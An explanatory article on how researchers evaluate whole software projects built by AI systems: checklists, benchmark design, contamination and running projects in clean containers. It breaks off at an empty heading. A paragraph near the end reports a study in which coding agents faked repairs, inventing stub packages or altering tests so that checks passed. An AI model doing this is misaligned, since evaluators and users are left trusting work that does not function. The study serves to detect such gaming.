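# Manual evaluation of software projects generated by AI

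## What manual evaluation is and why whole projects call for it

In manual evaluation of AI-generated software, people judge how well an AI system writes complete programs. Researchers give the system a written description of a program, called the project description. The system produces the generated project, a program of several files with its configuration and instructions. A person, called a rater, then runs the program and checks whether it meets each item on a list of requirements, which are things the program must do or have. Researchers have worked this way since at least 2023, mostly to compare AI systems, and they usually report the result as a percentage.

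Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *AgileCoder*, a system in which several instances of a language model are given different jobs (product manager, developer, tester and so on) and pass code back and forth. They collected 14 programming tasks to test it. The entire description of one task is "Create a snake game", but the rater's checklist has 26 items under ten headings. For example, the arrow keys must steer the snake, and food must appear at random positions but never on the snake's body. The game must end when the snake runs into a wall or itself, and the player must be able to restart it.

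Nguyen and colleagues ran each AI system three times on the same prompt, since a language model can write a different program each time. Developers with at least two years of Python experience then tried to start every program. A program that did not start scored zero. If a program started, the rater marked each item on the checklist as met or not met.

Suppose, to invent a result, that the game opens and plays well enough, but food sometimes lands on the snake, the player cannot restart, the screen has no instructions, and the program has neither animations nor visual effects. Five of the 26 items fail. The requirement score, which is the share of requirements that the rater marks as met, is then

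21 / 26 × 100% ≈ 81%.

The rater can reach that figure by pressing keys and watching the screen, without reading any code. Software engineers call this black-box testing.

Even here, some items take far more work to check than others. A rater can see at a glance whether the current score is on the screen. It is harder to check that food never appears on the snake. On a ten-by-ten board, with a snake that starts three squares long and grows by one square per meal, a faulty game that places food anywhere at random will put the first piece on the snake only 3% of the time. A rater who watches ten pieces appear has about a 54% chance of seeing the fault. Another item on the list is that the interface be "user-friendly", which no amount of play will settle.

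### How researchers grade short functions

Much of the earlier work on AI and programming needed no raters, because the tasks were smaller. The best-known example is HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Each problem gives the model the name of a Python function, its inputs and a short description, and the model writes the body. Unit tests, which are short pieces of code, then check the answer by calling the function with chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. If the function should add one to every number in a list, a test might pass in [1, 2, 3] and check for [2, 3, 4]. Running the tests costs almost nothing, and the same code normally gets the same result every time.

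The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. If a model makes n attempts and c of them pass, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, the plain share of attempts that pass. Researchers average the result over all the problems.

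All of this depends on the problem statement specifying the function's name and the form of its inputs and outputs, because the test needs both to call the function.

### Why the tests do not carry over

The prompt "Create a snake game" doesn't specify file or function names. One AI system might write a single file, another might write four files with different functions, and a third might produce a web page. A unit test written for one of these would crash on the other two, even if all three games were good. Much of what matters also appears on the screen or depends on timing. A programmer could write code to find the snake in a screenshot, but would need to know what the snake looks like, and the checklist allows either graphics or text characters.

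Qian, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDev*, gave much the same reason for not using pass@k on their own multi-agent system. They argued that test cases are often impractical for software with complex interfaces, frequent user interaction or feedback that varies from run to run. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *E2EDev*, attributed the difficulty more to vague descriptions. In their example, a dictionary tool should let the user "manage words", which could mean editing entries or bookmarking them, and nobody can write a systematic test until the meaning is settled. For web applications, they wrote finer requirements and attached fixed identifiers to the buttons and fields, so that one test can find the same button in many different designs. This makes automatic testing possible, but it also prescribes a part of the design that a bare project description leaves open.

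Some whole programs can be graded without a human judge. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark built with the evaluation group METR, an AI model has to rebuild an existing command-line program without seeing its source code, though it can run the original and read its documentation. Epoch AI grades each rebuilt program on hundreds to thousands of test inputs and requires exactly the same text output as the original. No rater is needed, even for the large programs, because the original's output defines what is correct. *Zero2Repo* (2026) similarly draws its specifications from real open-source projects and uses acceptance tests that the AI agent never sees while it works.

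Human raters are useful where no original exists to copy, where many designs would be acceptable, and where the behaviour is visual or interactive. A project's length alone does not call for them. Grading against an original also has the drawback that models may have seen the original code in training. The first 11 tasks in *Zero2Repo* come from well-known projects that models have very likely seen. Epoch AI could not rule out that memory of the original code helped on *MirrorCode*, although models rebuilt several programs that had passed a screen for memorisation.

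Another way to avoid raters would be to have the AI system write the tests as well as the program, but its tests may miss many faults. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents running on six recent frontier models wrote full test suites for 165 open-source applications from their specifications. The researchers then ran the suites on mutants, which are copies of a program with a deliberate fault. The best agent's suites caught 55% of the mutants, and four of the six agents stayed below 40%. As of October 2026, the same agents were much better at writing the applications themselves, and their programs passed up to 93% of the reference tests.

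There is also direct evidence that function-level scores are a poor guide to whole projects. Nguyen and colleagues compared their system with ChatDev and with MetaGPT, a 2023 system modelled on a software company's standard operating procedures. All three ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| System | HumanEval, pass@1 | Requirement score on 14 whole-program tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgileCoder | 70.5% | 57.8% |
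| ChatDev | 61.8% | 32.8% |
| MetaGPT | 62.8% | 7.7% |

ChatDev and MetaGPT score one point apart on HumanEval, but on whole programs ChatDev scores about four times as high. AgileCoder's lead is less convincing because its developers chose the tasks and ran the evaluation, but they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the gap between ChatDev and MetaGPT. Liu and colleagues later found the same order using automated tests and a different model, GPT-4o. ChatDev fully satisfied 42.7% of the requirements, while MetaGPT fully satisfied none.

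### Does it run, does it do what was asked, is it well built?

People often run these three questions together, and a project can do well on one and badly on another.

A snake game may run, open a window and draw a snake, but be useless because it ignores the arrow keys. Conversely, a program may contain working code for all 26 items but fail to start because its setup files leave out one dependency (an external software package it needs). Under the scoring rule of Nguyen and colleagues, it gets zero, the same as an empty file. That is defensible, since a user can't play a game that won't start, but the score doesn't show how close the program was to working.

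Researchers use the word "executability" for two different measures. Qian and colleagues use it for the share of projects that compile and run directly, and report 88% for ChatDev. Nguyen and colleagues use it for a requirement score, so a program that starts and meets four requirements out of ten has an executability of 40%. By their measure, ChatDev scored 32.8%. The two ChatDev figures are not comparable, since the tasks also differed, but a reader who assumed they measured the same thing would think ChatDev had become much worse within a year. The narrow sense, whether a project starts and runs, is more useful because "requirement score" already covers the rest.

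Raters matter most for judging whether a program does what was asked, and automated substitutes for them can go wrong. Qian and colleagues estimated this by computer, from the similarity in meaning between the project description and the code. ChatDev scored 0.80 and GPT-Engineer, a simpler single-agent system, scored 0.79, even though 88% of ChatDev's programs ran and only 36% of GPT-Engineer's did. The similarity score is therefore a poor guide to what a user would get.

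How well a program is built depends on how much of its code is duplicated, how tangled the code is, and how hard it would be to change. Playing the game will not reveal this. A version with the collision rules copied into five places can play exactly like a clean one, but adding a second player would be harder. Kashif, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, therefore examined the code separately. Their raters found that ten applications generated with Cursor, an AI code editor, met 91% of their requirements on average, but static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it, flagged thousands of design issues in the same applications.

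### From small games to large applications

Manual evaluation developed alongside the multi-agent systems of 2023 and 2024. MetaGPT's developers had people grade its output on the SoftwareDev task set. Qian and colleagues relied mainly on computed measures and used people to pick the better of two programs. Nguyen and colleagues published item-by-item checklists with their own task set, ProjectDev. The programs of that period were tiny by present standards, with ChatDev's averaging about four files and 144 lines. Meanwhile, according to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), other benchmark designers moved from single functions to existing code repositories, which an agent has to complete, edit or repair. In 2025 and 2026, more of them turned to building projects from scratch, and studies increasingly examined coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run commands and edit a project on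 their own. The applications that Kashif and colleagues studied averaged 16,965 lines, more than a hundred times the ChatDev figure, although a person guided Cursor through them feature by feature.

Agents can now produce programs of that size without such guidance, at least when they have an original to imitate. In Epoch AI's tests of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours and for $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. Agents still struggled with larger programs. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Citing METR's November 2026 update, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such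 as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Human raters have not become faster at checking programs to match the speed at which models write them. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 automatic tests. At one minute per test, a person would need about 33 hours to repeat those tests by hand, more than twice as long as the model took to write the program.

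## Choosing the projects and writing the requirements

Checking by hand is slow, so a study that relies on raters can include only a limited number of projects. Its designers have to decide which kinds of program to cover, how much detail to put in each project description, and which programming languages or libraries to name. Someone also has to write the requirements that the raters will use. These choices can change an AI system's score considerably.

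### Four sets of project descriptions

In 2023, MetaGPT's developers compiled SoftwareDev, a set of 70 tasks that includes small games, image-processing programs and data visualisations. But they compared MetaGPT with other systems on only seven tasks: Snake, a brick breaker, 2048, Flappy Bird, a tank battle, a viewer for Excel files and a customer database. They called these seven representative, though five are games. They reported an average grade over all 70 tasks for only one version of MetaGPT and for none of the other systems. That version averaged 3.36 out of 4 on all 70 tasks and 3.67 on the seven, so the seven were probably a little easier than the rest.

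The SoftwareDev descriptions vary widely in detail. The one for Snake is four words long, while the one for the customer database lists the five facts to store about each customer, the file to keep them in and the two software packages to use. To test whether detail matters, MetaGPT's developers lengthened five descriptions from an average of 13 words to 42. The average grade rose from 3.8 to 4.0, and the programs grew from 178 lines to 257. This is weak evidence either way, because a one-grade improvement in one of the five programs would account for the whole rise in the average, and no program could score above 4.

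Qian and colleagues aimed for breadth with SRDD, a set of 1,200 software descriptions in five areas (education, work, life, games and creation), with 40 subcategories of 30 descriptions each. The categories come from software platforms such as Google Play and the Microsoft Store. A language model generated the descriptions, starting from those of existing software, and people guided the editing. Nobody is likely to review a set this large item by item. If every description had a 26-item checklist, like the one for Snake, reviewing one program per description would require 31,200 judgements for each AI system, or 520 hours at one minute per judgement.

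ProjectDev, by Nguyen and colleagues, has only 14 tasks but about 270 checklist items, with the number per task ranging from 11 for a calculator to 30 for a brick breaker. Six tasks are games, and the others include a video player, a to-do list and a QR code generator. Eight of the 14 prompts are nearly identical to SoftwareDev prompts that MetaGPT's developers had published, including all seven from their comparison. A result on ProjectDev is therefore not a fully independent check on a result from SoftwareDev.

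For E2EDev, Liu and colleagues started from working software. They searched GitHub for web projects with more than 500 stars, and five reviewers tried about 158 candidates and kept 46. A project had to run in Chrome without major errors, behave correctly and be simple enough to evaluate in about five minutes. The reviewers rejected anything that needed extensive setup, such as configuring a database. The selected projects are mostly calculators, small games and similar tools, written in HTML, CSS and JavaScript.

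| Set | Projects | Origin of the descriptions | Requirements for each project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftwareDev (2023) | 70, with 7 used to compare systems | MetaGPT's developers | No list; raters gave an overall grade |
| SRDD (2023) | 1,200 | A language model, with human editing | No list |
| ProjectDev (2024) | 14 | Eight near-copies from SoftwareDev, six others | 11 to 30 items, which the AI system does not see |
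| E2EDev (2025) | 46 | Popular open-source web applications | 2 to 11, all included in the prompt |

### Who writes the requirements, and when

Language models drafted the requirements in E2EDev. One agent analysed the source code of each original application, and another turned the analysis into candidate requirements. People then checked these requirements against the running application in a browser and corrected about 20% of them. Before adopting this procedure, Liu and colleagues asked five people with no background in software testing to write requirements and tests by chatting with a language model. After a week, each had finished about five of their ten projects, and their agreement on test cases was only 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The agent-based procedure took an average of 3.5 hours per project.

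Taking requirements from an existing application guarantees that a program can meet all of them at once, because that application already does. The drawback is that the requirements describe one particular design. For example, a requirement for E2EDev's piano application specifies the folder that holds the sound files, the internal label that highlights a key, and how long the highlight lasts.

Researchers can also start with a full specification and shorten it. For *Agent4RE* (2026), a study of AI systems that write requirements rather than code, people read 50 finished specifications of real software and wrote a short project description for each. Anyone can check the full specification to see what the description leaves out.

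It is safer to write the list of requirements before any system runs. A researcher who has already seen several snake games might add "visual effects" because one game had nice ones, which would give a point to the system that made it. Even an early list can favour one system if the same people built both. Nguyen and colleagues built both AgileCoder and the ProjectDev checklists. AgileCoder has a product manager agent that turns each request into a list of tasks and acceptance criteria, and the checklists look similar. I see no sign that they were tailored to AgileCoder, but a system that begins by writing such a list may well have an advantage when raters use one. The concern is stronger in the study by Kashif and colleagues, where the tool under evaluation, Cursor, drafted the requirements file.

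### Requirements that the prompt leaves out

Raters of the snake game look for a restart option, animations, and visual effects when the snake eats or crashes. The four-word prompt mentions none of these, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to mark a game down for lacking them.

One argument for grading projects on requirements the prompt doesn't state is that people who ask for a program leave most of it unsaid. Someone who has to close and reopen a game after every crash will be annoyed, even if they never mentioned restarting. An AI system that fills in sensible details is more useful than one that needs everything spelled out, and a prompt containing all 26 items would test only whether the system follows instructions. Qian and colleagues noticed that ChatDev's agents often added features on their own, such as a graphical interface or increasing difficulty.

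In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They studied three writing tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) rather than whole programs. They collected 20 plausible requirements per task and put ten at a time into the prompt. Across three models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini), the outputs met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, but only 22.9% for requirements that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. If programs are similar, models that write a Snake game without being told to do either will more often show the score than keep food off the snake's body. Today's models are much stronger, so I expect higher percentages now, but the difference between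 the two kinds of requirement may well remain.

On the other hand, a plain game drawn in text characters is also a correct answer to the prompt. The animations are one person's idea of a good snake game, and the AI system has no way of learning about them.

The checklist for the Excel task includes features that the prompt doesn't request. The prompt asks for a program that uploads a spreadsheet and displays it, and says the program should be "concise, easy to maintain, and not over-designed". The checklist has 18 items, including sorting, filtering, choosing columns and downloading the result. On a literal reading, a program that does only what the prompt describes meets about five of the 18, or 28%. A system that ignored the instruction to keep the program simple and added the other features would score higher.

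The mismatch for 2048 looks like an editing slip. The SoftwareDev prompt was for a web game. Nguyen and colleagues dropped the words "for the web" from theirs, but two of their 19 checklist items still place the grid and the score on a web page. A strict rater would fail a good desktop version on both.

An unstated requirement may also test instructions built into the system rather than the model's ability to infer what the user wants. ChatDev gives its agents roles, one of which includes a preference for graphical interfaces. When Qian and colleagues removed the roles, the system defaulted to command-line programs. Whether a game has graphics can therefore depend on a line written by ChatDev's developers. The source of the graphics doesn't matter to a user, but it does to a researcher who wants to know what the underlying model can infer.

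OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, in which models add features to existing software and hidden tests grade the result. OpenAI applied a useful criterion for omissions, treating a prompt as faulty if it left out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, because of this fault or others, such as overly strict tests.

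By that standard, I would keep the restart option for Snake and drop the visual effects. The web page for 2048 clearly fails. People will disagree about some items, but they can settle these disagreements before any system runs by labelling each item as stated, inferable or extra, and then report a separate score for each group. The minimal Excel viewer would get five out of five on the stated items and none of the other 13, which is much more informative than an overall score of 28%.

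In E2EDev, Liu and colleagues avoided the dispute by putting every requirement into the prompt. This is fairer to the AI system but makes the prompts long, with about 340 words of requirements alone for an average project. Yang and colleagues found that the models they tested followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew, with accuracy falling by up to 19%. E2EDev therefore measures how well a system follows detailed requirements, whereas ProjectDev partly measures how well it guesses what a customer would like, so their scores would differ even if the same raters graded the same kinds of program.

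### Making a vague requirement checkable

One item on the Snake checklist is "Design a user-friendly interface with clear instructions and score display." This is partly a matter of taste, and it combines three requirements, so a rater has to decide how to score a game that displays the score but has no instructions. The score display is also a separate item, so a game without one can lose two points for one fault. Collisions have the same problem, since detecting that the snake has hit the wall and ending the game when it does are separate items, but a player sees them as one event.

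Liu and colleagues used a format from behaviour-driven development, a practice in which a team describes software through examples of its use. Each example gives a starting state, an action and an expected result, introduced by the words "Given", "When" and "Then". In one example for the piano, the page has loaded and the keys are visible. When the user clicks the white key for A, the note must play, and the key must light up and go dark again after 150 milliseconds.

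The "user-friendly" item could become three requirements of this kind:

| Starting state | Action | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The game has just opened | The rater presses nothing | The screen shows how to start and which keys steer the snake |
| A game is in progress | The snake eats a piece of food | The score on the screen goes up, and it does not cover the board |
| The snake has just hit a wall | The rater presses the restart key shown on the screen | A new game begins with a short snake and a score of zero |

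Raters can now answer yes or no, and a failure points to something a programmer could fix. But the three requirements don't cover everything "user-friendly" means. A game could meet them all and still draw red food on an orange board. Whoever wrote the list decided that instructions mattered more than colours, and another person might have chosen differently. Researchers who also want an overall impression can ask raters for it separately from the requirements.

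A well-chosen starting state makes rare faults much easier to find. A rater who watches the first ten pieces of food in a new game has about a 54% chance of seeing the misplaced-food fault described earlier. If the snake already fills 50 of the board's 100 squares, about half of the pieces will land on it, and the chance of seeing the fault within five pieces rises to about 97%. However, a rater would have to be good at the game to reach that state by playing.

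The expected result should also be something that the person or script checking it can verify. A script can time a highlight of 150 milliseconds, which a person can't do by eye. A person will notice at once if the piano is silent, but the published test for this example has an empty step where it should check the sound.

### From a set of projects to claims about coding systems

Suppose an AI system meets 80% of requirements on games and 40% on everything else. It would score 57% on ProjectDev, which has six games and eight other programs, and 69% on SoftwareDev, where five of the seven tasks are games. A company that makes no games should expect 40%. A reader who sees only "meets 69% of requirements" could badly misjudge how well the system would do on their own projects.

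The number of projects matters as well. If researchers drew them at random from all the programs people might want, the uncertainty in the average score would be roughly

± 2s / √n,

where n is the number of projects and s is the standard deviation of the scores between projects. Scores for whole programs vary widely, since some don't start at all. If s is 35 percentage points, the uncertainty is about ±19 points for 14 projects, ±10 for 46 and ±2 for 1,200. Repeating each prompt, as Nguyen and colleagues did, reduces the noise from the model but still leaves 14 projects. Comparisons between two systems on the same projects are often more precise than this, because a project that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other.

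None of the four sets is a random sample, and adding more projects of the same kind would not remove the bias. E2EDev leaves out applications that take long to set up or check, which probably excludes much of what businesses pay programmers to build. Liu and colleagues argue that small web applications are a lower bound, since a system that struggles with them is unlikely to manage anything more complex. I find that convincing, but a system that does well on calculators and piano keyboards may still fail to build payroll software. SRDD covers a much wider range of software, but it gives each of its 40 subcategories equal weight regardless of how often people ask for each, and its model-generated descriptions may be more alike than requests from real customers.

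### Tasks that a model may have seen before

A public task can end up in a model's training data, together with its solution. The best evidence comes from bug fixing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested three models for knowledge of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

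Memory can also make up for a missing requirement. In one of the tasks, the tests needed a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's history while working on the task. Anyone who saw only the finished code would credit the model with excellent inference. OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed, and found that 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description never mentioned.

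The same could happen with ProjectDev, because Nguyen and colleagues published all 14 prompts with their checklists in 2024. A model trained on them has already seen that the snake game should have a restart option and visual effects. Even without the checklists, models have surely been trained on many versions of Snake and 2048. The applications behind E2EDev are also public and popular, but the tasks were still hard for the models that Liu and colleagues tested. The best combination, GPT-Engineer running on Claude Haiku 4.5, fully met 54% of the requirements.

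Keeping tasks private helps, but it prevents outsiders from checking them. The MetaGPT paper prints only 11 of its 70 prompts, and Nguyen and colleagues cited the lack of public sets as a reason for releasing their own. They also said SRDD was not public, although Qian and colleagues link to their data on GitHub.

Writing new tasks takes a lot of work, but it mostly avoids the problem of models having seen the tasks in training, at least until the tasks become public. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has 186 whole-program tasks in 11 programming languages, with specifications and hidden tests written from scratch. The 13 models tested solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of them on the first attempt. In an audit, a language model judged that faulty tasks had changed the result in only 2.2% of attempts, so newly written tasks can be reliable.

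Contamination matters when an evaluation is meant to measure how well a model builds unfamiliar programs, but not when someone just wants an ordinary snake game. A researcher could start to test for it by changing a familiar task, for example by asking for a snake that gets shorter when it eats. If the model still produces a snake that grows, it is probably relying on snake games in its training data.

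## Running the generated project in a fixed environment

Evaluators run every project in a clean environment, which is a machine or container that they reset to a known state each time, so that scores don't depend on what a rater has already installed. For example, if a generated snake game uses pygame, a Python library for graphics and sound, but its setup files don't list it, the game will start for a rater who already has pygame and crash for one who doesn't. The same files could then score 81% on one laptop and zero on another.

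### The run, step by step

1. Reset the machine. Many researchers use a container, a sealed-off system with its own files and packages that runs on a shared computer. They delete it after each project and create a new one from the same saved image.
2. Install only what the project declares. A Python project usually lists its dependencies in a file called requirements.txt, and a package manager downloads everything on the list. The evaluator adds nothing, even if an omission is obvious.
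3. Follow the project's own instructions. If the README file gives a command for starting the game, the evaluator types exactly that command.
4. Start the program and see whether it runs.
5. Log the outcome, along with the commands, the installed versions, the full error message and the time taken, so that someone else can check a failure.

Evaluators have to decide in advance what counts as running. A script should finish without an error, but a game or a web server should start and keep running. Evaluators should also set a time limit. For instance, the official evaluator for Vision2Web, a website-building benchmark, gives a score of zero to any project that fails to deploy within ten minutes, according to *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (2026).

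Inspecting the setup files cannot replace running the project in the fixed environment. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) cites a comparison in which 90% of code repositories passed an automatic check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the researchers imported the packages inside the container.

### How many projects run unaided

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, tested 300 projects in this way. They gave the same 100 prompts (40 for Python projects, 35 for JavaScript and 25 for Java) to three coding agents: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1, OpenAI's Codex (version 0.52.0), and Google's Gemini agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every prompt, they requested a full list of dependencies with versions and told the agent to make the project "100% reproducible".

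The clean environment was a cloud machine running Ubuntu Linux with 91 packages (71 system and 20 user). After each project, the researchers reset the machine and checked that it had 91 packages again. Counting packages doesn't detect a changed version, so deleting the whole container is safer. Packages in the baseline can also hide omissions, because a project that needs one but doesn't declare it will still run.

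The researchers call their measure executable reliability. For an agent a, it is

E(a) = |{i : exec(Cᵢ, Dᵢ) = success}| / |P|,

where Cᵢ is the code that the agent wrote for prompt i, Dᵢ is the list of dependencies it declared, and |P| is the number of prompts. This is simply the share of prompts for which the project runs without help. If someone has to add one package or correct one typo, the project counts as a failure. Of the 300 projects, 205 ran, or 68.3%.

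| Agent | Python | JavaScript | Java | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini | 100.0% | 71.4% | 28.0% | 72.0% |
| Codex | 87.5% | 54.3% | 24.0% | 60.0% |
| All three | 89.2% | 61.9% | 44.0% | 68.3% |

The 44% average for Java describes all three agents poorly, since Claude Code reached 80% and the other two stayed below 30%. The overall figure also depends on the mix of languages, and would be 65% if each language had equal weight.

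Missing dependencies, which Vangala and colleagues set out to study, caused only 10 of the 95 failures. Bugs caused 50, including wrong file paths, uninitialised variables and several files combined into one. Another 16 projects were too malformed to process, 4 conflicted with the system, and 15 failed for other reasons, such as two packages that needed different versions of a third. Debugging took an average of 15 minutes per failed project, or about 24 hours in total.

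A project that runs may still do very little of what the prompt asked for. In *RepoGenesis*, by Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026), AI systems built web services from written specifications. The best deployment rate was 100%, but the best pass@1 score on the Python tasks was only 23.67%.

### Declared, installed and loaded dependencies

A project's declared dependencies are usually only a small part of what the package manager installs. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, give the example of a project that declares only pandas, a Python library for working with tables. The package manager also installs five other packages that pandas relies on directly or indirectly (numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six).

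The loaded dependencies are the packages that the program opens while it runs. If a project declares and installs a charting library but never uses it, that library is not loaded. To find the loaded packages, Vangala and Malik recorded which files each program opened. This method covers only one run, so it can miss a package needed for a feature that nobody tried. It also misses many C++ libraries, which become part of the program when it is built and leave no separate file to open.

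The opposite mistake is to use a package without declaring it. In the 2025 study, one machine-learning project declared scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib, but its code also used numpy. The project still ran because installing pandas also installs numpy. It loaded 52 packages in total.

Vangala and colleagues report that this growth averages 13.5 times and treat it as a reproducibility problem. That seems too harsh, because programmers normally declare only the packages they use directly and let the package manager find the rest. The average is also unreliable. For Python, the paper gives an average growth of 2.5 times in one place and 12.3 times in another, and its figures for the other two languages also conflict.

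Declaring unused packages is a clearer fault. In the 2026 study, about 49% of the packages declared in JavaScript projects were never loaded, compared with about 5% in Python and Java. Claude Code declared at least one outside package in 92% of the tasks that the language's standard library could have handled alone. Each extra package can fail to install, and Python, Java and C++ projects with longer dependency lists failed more often at the first attempt.

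### The follow-up study of October 2026

Vangala and Malik gave 50 tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist, in Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, which produced 600 projects. They then ran Claude Code twice more on every task to see how much its answers varied, bringing the total to 1,000. Each project ran in a new container with little more than the basic tools for its language. When a project failed, a researcher copied the error message into the conversation, and the agent had up to ten attempts to fix it. The researchers did all of this by hand because they found the failures too varied for a script to handle reliably.

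Repairs made an enormous difference. Only 18% of Claude Code's Java projects ran at the first attempt, but all of them ran eventually. Most repairs took three rounds or fewer. The results for C++ show how much the ranking of the agents can depend on the rules:

| Agent | C++ projects that ran at the first attempt | After up to ten repairs | First attempt, if no system library had been missing |
|---|---|---|---|
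| Claude Code | 36% | 100% | up to 92% |
| Codex | 44% | 94% | up to 54% |
| Gemini | 80% | 98% | 80% |

The last column is calculated from the published failure counts. Of Claude Code's 32 initial failures in C++, 28 happened because the container lacked a system library the project expected, such as OpenSSL for encryption. The prompt had described a clean machine with only the language's own tools, so it was fair to count these as failures. But many developers' computers have such libraries, and a researcher who included them in the baseline might have ranked Claude Code first instead of last.

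Claude Code also never declared the same set of packages in all three attempts at a task, in any language. Checking a published result therefore requires the original generated files, because a new project generated from the same prompt may fail for different reasons.

In their abstract, Vangala and Malik write that newer agents show "no meaningful improvement" in specifying dependencies. But they don't report a comparison of older and newer versions or name the exact models, so the claim is hard to assess. Compared with the 2025 results, Claude Code's first-attempt rate rose from 60% to 96% in JavaScript but fell from 80% to 18% in Java, and Gemini's fell from 100% to 32% in Python. The tasks, prompts and baselines changed along with the agents, so any of these could be responsible.

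*Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that stronger models produce fewer projects that fail to start. In this benchmark, 16 models built web applications. Among the five weakest models, 14% of applications never started, while the top models had no such failures. The models had up to five hours per application and could test it in a browser before submitting, which probably helped.

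### What to do when a project does not start

The simplest policy is to give a project that doesn't start a score of zero, as Nguyen and colleagues did. Evaluators can all apply this rule the same way, but it caps the average requirement score. If only 68.3% of projects start, the average can't exceed 68.3%, however good those projects are.

Evaluators can instead allow minimal repairs under written rules. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, where only two of nine programs ran unaided, Szych and Schwerk (2026) fixed logic errors only if the cause was easy to deduce from the error message. Allowing repairs is closer to how a programmer would use the code, but it requires judgement, and an evaluator may try harder to fix a project from a favourite system. The rules should therefore limit the repair time or the number of lines changed, and the person making the repairs should not know which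 system wrote the code.

The success rate depends heavily on which repairs the rules allow. In the 2025 study, adding the missing packages would have raised it from 68.3% to at most 71.7%, and fixing all the code bugs as well would have raised it to 88.3%. Some of those fixes would count as minimal repairs, such as giving a variable a starting value, but restoring several files that the agent had merged into one probably would not.

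The remaining option is to repair the programs and report how many repairs they needed. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) reports this as "human revision cost", the number of manual corrections a program needs, typically of up to three lines each. The average was 2.5 for ChatDev, 0.83 for MetaGPT, and 2.25 for MetaGPT without the feature that let it run its own code and fix errors. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They are also hard to reconstruct, because averaging whole numbers of corrections over the seven comparison tasks should give a multiple of one seventh, and none of the three figures is one.

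Counting corrections works poorly for programs that nobody can repair. Hong and colleagues also report an average of 0.51 corrections for the version without that feature across all 70 SoftwareDev tasks, but this average excludes every program that received the lowest grade. A system could therefore appear to need fewer corrections because its worst programs were beyond repair. The count also ignores the time spent finding each correction, and a one-line fix can take an hour. Vangala and colleagues reported minutes of work, which is a more useful measure, although it depends on the skill of the person doing the repairs.

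A hypothetical example with three generated snake games and the 26-item checklist shows how the choice affects a requirement score. The first game meets 21 items and the second meets 24. The third doesn't start because its setup files omit pygame, but it would meet 23 once someone added the missing line.

| Policy | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failed | 81% | 92% | 0% | 58% |
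| Allow minimal repairs | 81% | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Count repairs as a cost | 81% | 92% | 88%, after one correction | 87%, with 0.33 corrections per game |

The evaluator has to try the unrepaired project first under any of these policies, so publishing both scores and a list of the repairs takes little extra work. Readers who can't program can then use the 58% score, and professional developers can use the 87% score.

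If an AI agent makes the repairs, the rules also need to forbid fake ones. An agent that can't install a sound library might write an empty module with the same name, and the game would then start but play no sound. Matter tested for this with repositories that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain. The tests passed in all 16 runs of one setup agent running on Qwen3.5 Plus, which was possible only if the agent had invented a replacement or changed the tests. Adding a rule against replacements to the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. A direct rule combined with a clear way to stop and report the problem worked best. With both, a simpler agent that Matter built for the purpose didn't cheat in any of 16 runs.

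### Databases and paid services

Some projects can't work fully on a clean machine even if they have no faults. An online shop needs a database and a way to take payments, and a weather app needs a source of forecasts. In the 2025 study, 14 projects ran but needed such a service. Vangala and colleagues counted them as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the overall success rate from 68.3% to 73.0%.

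Vangala and Malik avoided the problem by choosing tasks that need no outside services. Tran and colleagues instead gave their agents a database, a test mail server, and the payment service Stripe in test mode, all in isolated containers. This is more work for the evaluators, but it lets them include programs closer to what businesses need. It also makes the benchmark harder. Across all 16 models, the average score was 34% on tasks that needed neither email nor payments and 13% on tasks that needed both. Only seven tasks needed both, and they may have been harder in other ways too. Still, a benchmark that leaves out such tasks will probably make AI systems look better than they are.

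If evaluators can't supply a service, they can mark the requirements that depend on it as untestable and report how many there were. Marking them as failed would penalise a project for something the evaluators didn't provide.

### Package versions that change over time

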